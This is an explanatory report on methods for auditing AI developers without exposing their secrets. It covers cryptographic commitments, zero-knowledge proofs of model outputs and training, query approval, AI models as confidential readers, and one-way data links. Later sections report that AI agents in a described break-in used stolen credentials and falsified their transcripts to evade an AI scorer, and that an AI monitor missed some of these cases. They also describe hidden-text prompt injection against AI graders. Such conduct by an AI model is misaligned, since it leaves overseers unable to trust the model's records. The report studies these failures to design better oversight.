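A cryptographic commitment is a published fingerprint that identifies one exact file without revealing its contents. Suppose a developer publishes the fingerprint of its model's weights on 1 March. An auditor tests the model in April, and in June she wants to know whether customers are using the same model. Both times, she watches the developer's machine calculate the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, using software she has inspected, and compares it with the one from March. If the developer had retrained the model even slightly in between, the fingerprints would differ.

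Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write a commitment as

*com* = Commit(*m*; *ρ*),

where *m* is the file and *ρ* is a random string. A commitment must be *binding*, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different files that fit the same *com*. It must also be *hiding*, so that *com* reveals nothing about *m*. The random string matters most when the secret is short. If a developer published the plain fingerprint of last year's number of serious incidents, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. With a long random string mixed in, this guessing no longer works, and the developer reveals the string when it reveals the number.

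A developer can also reveal just part of a file it has committed to. It splits the file into, say, 2²⁰ blocks (about a million) and calculates a fingerprint for each. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until only one is left, which serves as the commitment. To show that a block belongs to the file, it reveals the block and 20 other fingerprints, one for each round of pairing. This structure, called a Merkle tree, would suit an incident log. The developer could commit to the log every month, and the auditor could later pick reports to read, knowing that nobody had rewritten them since.

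A commitment doesn't show that the file was complete or genuine when the developer committed to it. Developers may also serve compressed copies of a model, each with its own fingerprint, so they would have to commit to every version.

### Proving a score of 90 out of 100

An auditor has to be on site to watch the developer's machine, but a zero-knowledge proof lets her check a claim about the committed model from anywhere. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the whole process on several kinds of small model. The example claim in this section is that the committed model scored at least 90 out of 100 on a particular multiple-choice test.

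The developer first commits to the weights *W*. The auditor then supplies the questions *q*₁ to *q*₁₀₀ and the correct answers *a*₁ to *a*₁₀₀. If *f*(*q*, *W*) is the model's answer to question *q*, the developer has to prove that it knows *W* and *ρ* for which

*com* = Commit(*W*; *ρ*) and Σᵢ 1[*f*(*q*ᵢ, *W*) = *a*ᵢ] ≥ 90.

The bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The developer runs the model on the questions and keeps every intermediate number. Software turns the calculation into a huge set of whole-number equations that all hold only if every step is correct. Some steps are awkward to write as equations, so the software checks them against a table of permitted inputs and outputs.

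The auditor can't check billions of equations one by one, and many of them contain secrets, so she relies on random challenges. Suppose the developer claims that two lists of a million numbers are identical. Each list can serve as the coefficients of a polynomial, and comparing the two polynomials at one random point replaces a million comparisons. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the auditor picks that point from *p* possibilities, a false claim passes with a probability of at most *d*/*p*. With *d* at about a million and *p* at about 2¹²⁴, that is roughly 5 in 10³².

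Many proofs about AI models use a more elaborate version called the sumcheck protocol. It reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*), so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. The commitment stops the developer from changing its numbers after seeing a challenge. Software usually derives the challenges from a fingerprint of everything the developer has already sent, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later without a live exchange.

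Finally, the auditor gives a checking program the commitment, the test, the pass mark and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects. In the notation below, *x* is the public statement, *w* is the secret evidence (here *W* and *ρ*), and *R* is the set of pairs in which the evidence supports the statement. P is the honest prover's method and V is the verifier's.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
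|---|---|---|
| Completeness | An honest developer can prove a true claim | If (*x*, *w*) ∈ *R*, then Pr[V accepts P's proof] ≈ 1 |
| Soundness | A cheating developer can almost never prove a false claim | If no *w* fits *x*, then Pr[V accepts] ≤ *ε* for any feasible cheating method |
| Zero knowledge | The proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true | A simulator *S* without *w* can produce *S*(*x*) that looks the same as what V sees |

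The last property means that someone without the secret could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange, so the exchange can't have given the secret away. Audits also need a stronger form of soundness, which Luck and colleagues call knowledge soundness. Weights that score 90 surely exist, so the developer has to prove that it has such weights and that they are the ones it committed to.

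The zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the proof itself, so the developer can still reveal too much in what it publishes alongside it. In the simplest method South and colleagues describe, the developer publishes a separate proof for each question together with the model's answer, but a rival could use the answers to distill the model. A further proof can hide the answers and reveal only the score, though this takes more computation. Their system also revealed the model's general architecture.

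This method also doesn't hide the auditor's questions from the developer, which has to run its model on them. An auditor who wants to reuse her questions, or who has hazardous questions about viruses, would still need an enclave.

### How large a model, and how long it takes

The systems that South and colleagues built on could handle only small models. An earlier system, ZKML, took about an hour to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The table gives reported results for leading systems since then. These systems ran on different hardware, so their times are not directly comparable.

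| System | Largest model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per pass | Not given | Not given |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds | Not given |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second | Not given | 4.6 to 8.3 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | 141 MB |
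| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens per second | 17 seconds | 18.8 MB |

FlashProve handled by far the largest model. Anthropic's researchers built it with colleagues at institutions including EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether a routing service has secretly swapped the model for a cheaper one, or whether an attacker has altered its replies. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so the larger figure slightly overstates what the system achieved. The model is also public, so Anthropic was not yet relying on the system to protect its own secrets.

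Proving an answer with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it normally, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The developer must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes 39 minutes. An enclave slowed Pour Demain's test by only about 7%. But an audit uses a tiny share of a model's total computing, so even a 72-fold increase can be acceptable. If each of the 100 questions filled FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, proving the answers would take about 16 minutes on one H100. Checking the proofs one after another would take about 28 minutes, and storing them would take 1.9 gigabytes.

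Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's first choice for what comes next. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer such as "B". For a longer reply, FlashProve can check every token, but against a looser standard than whether it was the model's first choice. It doesn't check the random choices that models normally make when they write, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete. Solberg built a competing system, but also reports that FlashProve has smaller proofs and protects the weights better.

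Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. It can handle 16,384 tokens, which took 398 seconds to prove. A 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents in rented computing. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. Neither system is yet enough for a long chain of reasoning from a secret model.

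The two systems also prove claims about a slightly different model from the original. GPUs round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers, whereas a proof needs exact arithmetic. Both systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. On a general-knowledge test, its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals. A difference that small could still decide whether a model reaches 90. Either the developer would have to serve customers the converted model, or the auditor would have to treat the proven score as an estimate of the original model's score.

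The auditor and the developer also have to trust the software. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol has all three properties in the table above. They also wrote a second, slower checking program in Lean to compare with the fast one. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. A mistake in the checking program could let a false claim through, while a mistake in the proving program is more likely to hurt the developer by leaking part of its weights.

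### Sampling, and computing on shared secrets

Checking only part of the calculation is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals a few of them, along with the weights that connect them. On Llama-2-7B, a public model with 7 billion weights, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The sampling method took milliseconds for each step the paper timed, including 12 milliseconds for checking. However, it reveals some weights every time and can miss a change in the parts that stay hidden.

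*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling to whole layers of a model, and its largest test was a single run on Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers. If a developer tampered with one layer and the auditor checked eight at random, she would have a 10% chance of catching the tampering. The developer must be unable to influence which layers she checks, or it could keep retrying until the sample missed the altered layer.

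*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three developers had 4, 7 and 2 serious incidents and want to publish only the total. Each developer splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, such as 31, −50 and 23 for the first developer, then keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. Each developer adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to 13. No developer has seen another's number, although two of them could work out the third's by sharing their own.

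The same idea, with far more arithmetic, would let a developer supply its weights and an auditor supply her questions, with both learning only the score. This would protect her questions without an enclave. But as Xia and colleagues point out, multi-party computation alone provides confidentiality and doesn't verify that the developer supplied the right model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a check on the model and reports a speed about 15 times that of a leading zero-knowledge method for one pass of Llama-2-7B. The check gives weaker guarantees than the zero-knowledge method, and Llama-2-7B is far smaller than the models auditors most need to test.

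### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training would show that a developer made a committed model from committed data by a stated procedure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists what such a proof would catch, including forbidden training examples, skipped updates and altered settings.

It would also let an auditor work out how much computing the training used. For an ordinary model, which uses all its weights for every token, the number of operations is roughly

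*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and regulators currently rely on developers to report the figure themselves.

Proofs about training have progressed more slowly than proofs about answers, because training involves many more steps and each one also changes the weights. Early systems dealt with small models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes ZKAudit, which could check an image classifier's training data for copyrighted material. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended proofs to the fine-tuning, or further training, of finished language models with up to 13 billion weights. It covers a kind of fine-tuning that needs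 less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Even so, one step at the largest size takes about four minutes to prove, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a million such steps would take one GPU almost eight years.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, this takes 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. The researchers got that figure by timing separate operations on artificial data and adding up the times, without running a real model from start to finish. The proof doesn't cover the training steps, so it can't show how much computing the developer used.

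*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to verify a full training run. Before the run starts, the developer commits to the model's design, its starting weights and the data. During the run, the developer's computers commit to selected intermediate results at every step, while a device installed by the auditor takes fingerprints of the traffic between the computers. Without the device, the developer could invent commitments for a run that never happened. Once the record is final, the auditor picks steps at random, and the developer reruns them and proves that the results match the record.

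Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Baker and colleagues had estimated that existing methods add roughly 500,000 times the original computation. Most of the difference comes from proving only a sample of steps. But nobody has built the system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype would take about three years and require solving 13 open problems. Their cost estimate leaves out the cost of making the proofs and assumes a simpler way of dividing the work among chips than Meta used for Llama 3.1, the model on which they based the figures. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights at a time, such as Llama 4 Maverick. Both are now common among leading models.

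As with samples of training data, random checks would catch widespread cheating but not rare cheating. If 1% of the steps were false, 500 checks would almost certainly find one, which would expose a developer that had greatly understated its computing. If only one step out of a million used forbidden papers, the same 500 checks would have a 0.05% chance of finding it.

Baker and colleagues describe an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs in which trusted computers rerun parts of the training from saved copies of the model. Researchers still have to develop ways to detect data and code designed to fool this check. With either approach, the auditor learns only about runs the developer has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for undeclared runs by measuring a data centre's electricity use and comparing it with what the declared runs should need.

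### How a valid proof can mislead

Luck and colleagues showed that a bad model can pass a sound proof. In their example, an insurer must prove that its claims model is accurate but sees the auditor's test cases beforehand. The insurer builds a training set that contains every test case with the correct answer, then surrounds each one with almost identical cases that have the wrong answer. A model honestly trained on this data is right on the test cases and wrong nearly everywhere else. In one of their experiments, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same source.

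The insurer committed to its model, trained it as promised and proved a true score, so nothing in the cryptography failed. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data didn't reliably reveal the trick. Of nine published proof schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, six were at least partly open to attacks of this kind. Their main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, but a language model could get a similar result by memorising the test.

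Their remedy is to change the order, so that the developer commits to the model before the auditor draws fresh questions, and makes its proof only after that. The test also needs enough questions. For a test of *n* questions and a tolerance of *δ*, the chance of wrongly passing or failing a model is at most 2*e*^(−2*nδ*²). With 10,000 questions and a tolerance of two percentage points, that is below 0.1%. If the developer claims an error rate of at most 10%, the auditor would accept up to 12% on the test and could then be confident that the true rate was no higher than 14%. At FlashProve's speed, 10,000 full-length questions would take about 26 hours to prove on one GPU, so a test of this size is practical.

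The developer also has to fix the claim in advance. A model that gets 85% of questions right on average has about a 10% chance of scoring 90 or more on a random set of 100. A developer that tried ten such sets would have a 65% chance of reaching 90 at least once, and it could publish a valid proof of that score without disclosing the others. The commitment should therefore cover the scoring rule, the pass mark, the wording of the instructions and the number of attempts, as well as the model.

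A test can be poor even if everyone follows the rules. If a developer proves that its model answered only 10 of 100 questions about viruses correctly, the model might still have been able to do better, which is the usual problem with black-box tests.

Finally, customers may not be using the committed model, and the developer may have other models too. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge a reply after receiving it, which would require the developer to prove that the committed model generated it. If the developer had secretly sent 1% of its customers' requests to a cheaper model, 500 random challenges would catch it more than 99% of the time. Proving one reply in every thousand would add about 7% to the developer's total computation, even if each proof took 72 times as much computation as a normal reply. This works only if the proof covers the whole reply, including the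 random choices made in generating it.

### Whether public proofs could replace the auditor

South and colleagues want users to be able to verify a model's properties without testing it themselves or trusting its provider. If anyone can check a proof, a trusted auditor may seem unnecessary. Relying on a proof avoids the risk that an auditor will later take a job with a rival, and the developer can't redact the proof after publication. The auditor also never receives the weights, so she can't lose them.

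But the insurer's trick relies on the insurer knowing the test, and if the test is public, the developer knows it too. Someone independent therefore has to write new questions and keep them secret until the developer has committed to its model. Unless the test is multiple-choice, someone also has to judge the written answers. Someone has to check that the equations in the proof match the claim in the press release. The training proposal even needs an auditor to install equipment in the data centre. Developers will also choose to prove the claims that make them look good, so a person with access has to ask about the rest.

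Many of the claims in an audit aren't about calculations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's governance and safety culture as well as its models, and no calculation can show whether engineers feel able to report a problem. A developer could prove that a committed incident log contains fewer than ten serious entries, but not that staff recorded every incident or graded each one fairly.

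Public proofs are therefore more likely to reduce what an auditor must be trusted with than to replace her. Their most promising use is routinely proving that the model now answering customers is the one she tested. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want such proofs, which would also reveal tampering by an employee.

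It would also help with the problem of audit reports going out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If each report included the model's fingerprint, proofs could show customers when the report no longer applied, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design but without the enclaves.

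## Letting software read the secrets and report an answer

A zero-knowledge proof suits a claim that can be written as equations, such as a test score. But much of an auditor's evidence is in ordinary records, where the answer may depend on what a paragraph means. Software can still process those records on the developer's side and give the auditor only a table, a short summary or a yes-or-no answer.

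### Sending the question to the data

In *query approval*, the auditor writes a program to answer her question. The developer reads the program, runs it on the real data and sends back the result. OpenMined built PySyft, the software used in the 2024 enclave pilot, for this kind of work.

The first large trials involved social media. After a terrorist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call to fight extremist content online. By November 2023, four outside researchers had used PySyft to study the recommendation algorithms of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website.

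Beers and Toner describe the steps at Dailymotion. The company put a dataset on a secure server, listing each video's title and tags and how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. It gave the researchers mock data in the same format for testing their program. The researchers then sent Dailymotion the program and an explanation of what they wanted to learn. Dailymotion approved the program and ran it, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread content more evenly.

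LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each showing the top post in one user's feed during one session. OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, says LinkedIn required *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each answer to hide any one person's contribution. If *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ only in one person's data, then for every possible answer *r*,

Pr[the answer from *D* is *r*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[the answer from *D*′ is *r*].

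A smaller *ε* means more noise and more privacy. At *ε* = 0.1, one person's data can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely, and a simple count of users would typically be off by about ten. The *ε* values of the questions add up, so the data's owner sets a limit on the total, called a privacy budget. With a budget of 1, the researchers could ask ten questions at *ε* = 0.1.

An error of ten doesn't matter in a count of millions of ChatGPT conversations, but it would ruin a check on whether a developer had fewer than ten serious incidents. Differential privacy also protects people rather than companies, so if a developer wanted to hide what share of its training data was computer code, the noise it adds would barely change the figure.

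Two trials with willing companies can't show that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight, as *OpenMined* concludes. The companies could refuse any question, which is why Beers and Toner want laws to back up important research that an owner would rather decline. The software also wasn't ready for private data without OpenMined's help. It has since become easier to install. In a later university trial, one participant's first installation took more than two months and a repeat took two hours, according to OpenMined's *NAIRR Project on Privacy-Preserving Student Retention Research*.

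### What a search of hidden training data missed

A trial by OpenMined and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research lab, came closer to an AI audit. EleutherAI hosted a private set of more than 200,000 training documents, including some biology documents from the UK AI Safety Institute. The evaluator had to find out, without reading the documents, whether they covered three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. She wrote a keyword search, tested it on mock data and sent it for approval. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 documents that the search flagged and released only a summary.

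| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search answered the yes-or-no question correctly, but for two of the three agents it missed about 40% of the relevant documents. EleutherAI could calculate this only because it already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know that for a developer's real dataset, so the auditor would see a number without knowing how much the search had missed. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure a search's accuracy on their own data first. An auditor could also write 50 documents, have the developer mix them into the dataset, and count how many the search finds.

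EleutherAI lists proving that the search ran on the promised data as future work. Query approval makes this problem worse because the developer sees each query before answering it. A developer that saw a search for virology papers could remove them from the dataset and then run the search correctly. The developer could be prevented from doing this if it had to make a cryptographic commitment to the dataset before the auditor sent any queries, but it could still leave papers out from the start.

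The developer takes a risk too, because a program can hide stolen data in a harmless-looking result. An average printed to 15 decimal places can hold about 50 bits, or six characters of secret text, in digits nobody would read. A reviewer could round the answer to remove those digits. They would also probably spot the trick in a 20-line program, but might miss it in one of 5,000 lines.

### An AI model as the reader

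Counting words won't show whether an incident was serious or a safety committee had real doubts. For material too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries or analyses. The auditor and developer would agree on a model, its instructions and the form of the answer. The model would process the documents on a protected computer, a filter would check the output, and the computer would erase everything except the answer.

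Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* that a capable model could act as a trusted intermediary. They would restrict its inputs and outputs and have it keep no memory of earlier work. The lack of memory is an advantage over a person in a clean room, who can't forget what she read.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls one version an "Evaluations Bot" and estimated in June 2025 that this kind of system was one to four years away. It warns that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy enough, and that models must first become harder to trick.

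*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype that runs a language model inside a secure enclave, where it answers questions about a private document. In one example, the document is about the history of English, and its owner wants to keep three names in it secret. Someone may ask in which century the Vikings conquered the region and get the answer "ninth century", but should never see the names.

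Duddu and He point out that the enclave doesn't stop the model from repeating a secret in its answer, so they trained the model to resist attempts to extract the secrets word for word. A second program checks each answer and rewords any that give a secret away indirectly. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks.

Names are easier to protect than most of a developer's secrets. An unusual way of rewarding a model during training, for example, has no fixed wording, and a reworded description would be just as useful to a rival. A safer approach is to limit the answers the model can give. *Trident* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents from malicious text, gives one model sole access to the untrusted data. That model has no tools or memory, and other models may read its answers only if they come from a list fixed beforehand. For an audit,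 the list might be "approved before release", "approved after release" and "cannot tell", which would release less than two bits of information per question.

Trials with a developer's real secrets are scarce. Duddu and He used benchmark questions with known answers, and *Trident* is about agents rather than audits. The best evidence on AI readers comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators used AI because they had far too many records to read, not to limit access, since they could read the records themselves.

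### Choosing the reader, and writing for it

A developer that supplies the model is in effect auditing itself. If the auditor supplies it, the developer has to worry that the auditor trained it to leak secrets through its choice of words. For example, a summary with 50 places where the model could write either "large" or "big" can carry 50 hidden bits. A reasonable compromise is a public model that neither side trained, with instructions both have read and a fingerprint both have checked. The two sides could also run two models from different companies and have a person investigate any disagreement.

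The Hugging Face investigators had no such choice. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

The developer's staff also write the documents, so they could hide instructions to the model in them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers the same problem in grant applications, where an applicant could use white text on a white page to tell the AI scoring them to give full marks. A fixed list of answers limits the damage, because a hidden instruction can't make the model reveal a secret that isn't on the list. But it can still change the answer from "approved after release" to "approved before release". Converting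 every file to plain text and showing it to a neutral person would expose crude attempts.

OpenAI's agents tried something similar without any human telling them to. They wrongly believed that an AI scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Some made the record show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found at least one falsified entry in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and all the falsifications were small-scale. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts and missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

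### How often the reader is wrong

The investigators' AI analysts also made ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check.

They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analyst described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because "the board" had approved, meaning the agents' own unauthorised message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

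Albergotti concludes that using AI to watch AI falls short today. Wijk and colleagues are less negative. They think a careful human would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI the investigation would have been impossible in the time they had. They caught these errors by checking the transcripts, but in a confidential audit, an auditor who receives only the answer can't do that.

Even a fairly accurate reader can get a small count badly wrong. Suppose a log contains 1,000 incident reports, of which eight are serious. The model recognises 90% of serious incidents and wrongly marks 2% of the others as serious. On average it will report

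0.90 × 8 + 0.02 × 992 ≈ 27

serious incidents, and the developer's true claim of fewer than ten will look false. If there were really 12, the average would be about 31. False alarms alone often vary by four or five, so the auditor couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. It would be better to have a person read the 27 or so flagged reports in a clean room. She would read less than 3% of the log and could throw out the false alarms, though not recover the serious reports that the model had missed.

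To measure the model's error rate, the auditor can write fictional reports, decide the right answers with other experts, and mix the reports in with the real ones. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 fictional reports, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such reports is below 1%. This helps only if her reports resemble the real ones, which she hasn't seen, so the developer could give her a few old reports as a guide.

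### Challenging an answer without seeing the source

An auditor who doubts an answer first needs to know what produced it. Bicakci proposes a signed, timestamped record of the model, the scoring rules and the result, along with fingerprints of the original document and of the text the model received. A developer then couldn't switch unnoticed to a more lenient model or a different file. An arbitrator could also use the record to repeat the test later, but it wouldn't show that the answer was right.

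The auditor could then ask for another run with a different model or a reworded question. If she still had doubts, a neutral person who had signed a confidentiality agreement could read a random sample of the documents. If the model had got 5% of all the documents wrong, a sample of 60 would include at least one error about 95% of the time. The contract should give the auditor a set number of these challenges, so the developer can't refuse them one by one.

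Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that a developer cannot, in general, prove that the judgement was sound without revealing the secret. They study claims that depend on an outside source of answers, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test.

In their hard case, the secret *w* is one of 2^*m* possible strings. An outside source gives random answers to *m* questions about each string, and *w* is valid if all its answers are 0. A cheating prover can pick any *w*, pretend that every answer was 0 and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. The checker can catch the lie only by asking the real source about *w*, which requires learning *w*. Similarly, a business partner can't send a secret molecule to its own laboratory without having the molecule.

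Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around this. If the outside source signs each answer, the developer can use the signatures in a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose a neutral expert reads every report in a committed incident log and signs a grade for each. The developer could then prove to the auditor, without showing any reports, that the expert graded fewer than ten as "serious". An AI model in a secure enclave could do the grading instead, with the hardware signing its answers. Either way, the grader has access to the reports, and the auditor has to trust that the grades are sound and the signing key is secure.

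### A box that shows only yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. They want to know whether a sealed container holds a real warhead, but measuring its radiation could reveal the weapon's design. An *information barrier* takes the measurement and shows inspectors only the answer. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a system that tested a secret weapon component for properties such as the presence of plutonium and a mass above an agreed threshold.

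A detector measures the radiation and passes the data to a computer in a shielded case. The computer compares the data with the agreed limits and turns on a green or red light for each property. It then erases the measurements, and a switch cuts the power if anyone opens the case.

The warhead's owner fears that the box contains a hidden recorder, while the inspector fears that someone has rigged it to show green. One solution is for the owner to supply ten identical boxes. The inspector picks one to use and takes another away to dismantle. If the owner had rigged all ten, she would find out, and if only one were rigged, she would have a 10% chance of using that one. The box she used stays with the owner, in case it recorded anything. Both sides can also test the box on harmless material that should turn the light red.

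For an AI audit, the box could be a simple computer that reads the incident log and shows green if the log contains fewer than ten serious entries. The auditor could test it with an invented log containing 12 serious entries. But the comparison has a serious weakness, because a warhead's radiation comes from the object itself, while people at the developer write the incident log and can leave incidents out.

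Physical measurements of a data centre are a closer match. Baker and colleagues describe devices, inspected by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between AI chips and check it against what the developer said the chips were doing. The confidential analysis would run on small groups of computers that both sides can guard. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this equipment.

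A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal an exact figure. An auditor who could choose a new threshold each time could ask whether a training run used more than 500 units of computing, then more than 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers would identify any whole number from 1 to 1,000. The two sides should therefore fix the questions before the box receives any data.

### A one-way link and what fits through it

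A *one-way link*, often called a data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. A typical version has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending data back. Power stations and armed forces use such links to get readings out of a protected network without giving hackers a way in.

At an AI developer, a program inside the protected network could prepare a daily message for the auditor. It might contain the fingerprint of the model serving customers, the number of chip-hours used and the number of safety alarms. A separate, very simple device would check that the message had the agreed length and format, then send it at a fixed time so that nobody could hide information in the timing. The auditor's receiver would check a digital signature. The auditor can't ask for a lost message to be resent, so the device should send each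 one several times, and the contract should require the developer to explain any day without a message.

The fibre controls only the direction of travel. The simple device protects the secrets by limiting how much can leave. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each contains 8 trillion bits, so at 1,000 bits a day copying it would take

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8 billion days,

or about 22 million years. Compressing the weights to half their size would still leave 11 million. The table compares this with faster channels.

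| What leaves the developer | Time to copy the model | Secrets of 1,000 bits it could carry each day |
|---|---|---|
| A signal of 1,000 bits a day | 22 million years | 1 |
| A one-page summary of 3,000 characters a day | About 900,000 years | 24 |
| A connection of a million bits per second | 93 days | 86 million |
| A connection of a billion bits per second | 2 hours and 13 minutes | 86 billion |

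A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, enough for an instruction such as "train on the hardest 10% of problems last and halve the learning rate every 2 trillion tokens". This example is invented, but a real one would fit in a single day's message and could save a rival months of experiments. Telling the rival which of six training methods worked best would take only three bits.

Limiting the volume of data that leaves therefore protects weights far better than ideas. Copying the model would still take 22,000 years if the developer made the daily signal a thousand times larger, but even ten bits a day could leak a valuable idea within a week. To protect ideas, the developer has to control what the bits can mean by reading the program that writes the message, allowing only agreed values, and rounding the numbers.

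Even then, the agreed answer may be secret. An auditor looking for undisclosed training may need to know how many chip-hours a new model took, which a rival would also like to know. The program could make the comparison internally and report only whether the declared runs account for at least 95% of the chips' use. If the auditor needs the number itself, the developer has to trust her with it.

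## Choosing and combining the pathways

A developer and an auditor can use different methods for different parts of an audit. For example, the auditor might read incident reports in a locked room, test the model in an enclave and use a fingerprint to check which version customers get. The table compares the options. Its set-up times and costs are rough estimates for one large developer, and they assume that the two sides have already agreed on what the auditor may examine.

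| Method | Best suited to | What the auditor could still leak | Who else must be trusted | Open-ended inquiry? | Set-up time | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and contracts | Almost everything; most other methods need them too | Everything she sees | Whoever does the background checks | Yes | Weeks | Low | In use |
| Divided access | Secrets worth little in pieces, such as a training method | Her own share | A lead auditor who sees all the pieces | Limited | Weeks | Moderate | Usable now |
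| Clean room | Security flaws, full incident reports, training code | What she remembers | Staff who load the files and check her notes | Yes, within the files and tools supplied | Weeks | Moderate | Usable now |
| Company-issued laptop | Summaries, policies, logins to a model | What she remembers or photographs | Staff who monitor the laptop | Yes, within the permitted systems | Days to weeks | Low | In use |
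| Embedded auditor | Daily practice, internal systems, conversations with staff | What she remembers, including unrelated secrets | Managers who set the scope | Yes, more than with any other method | Months | High | Pilots since March 2026 |
| Secure enclave | Secret tests of a secret model | The agreed result | Chip maker, host of the machine, people who check the code | Only with newly approved code | Months | Moderate | Tried on one small secret model |
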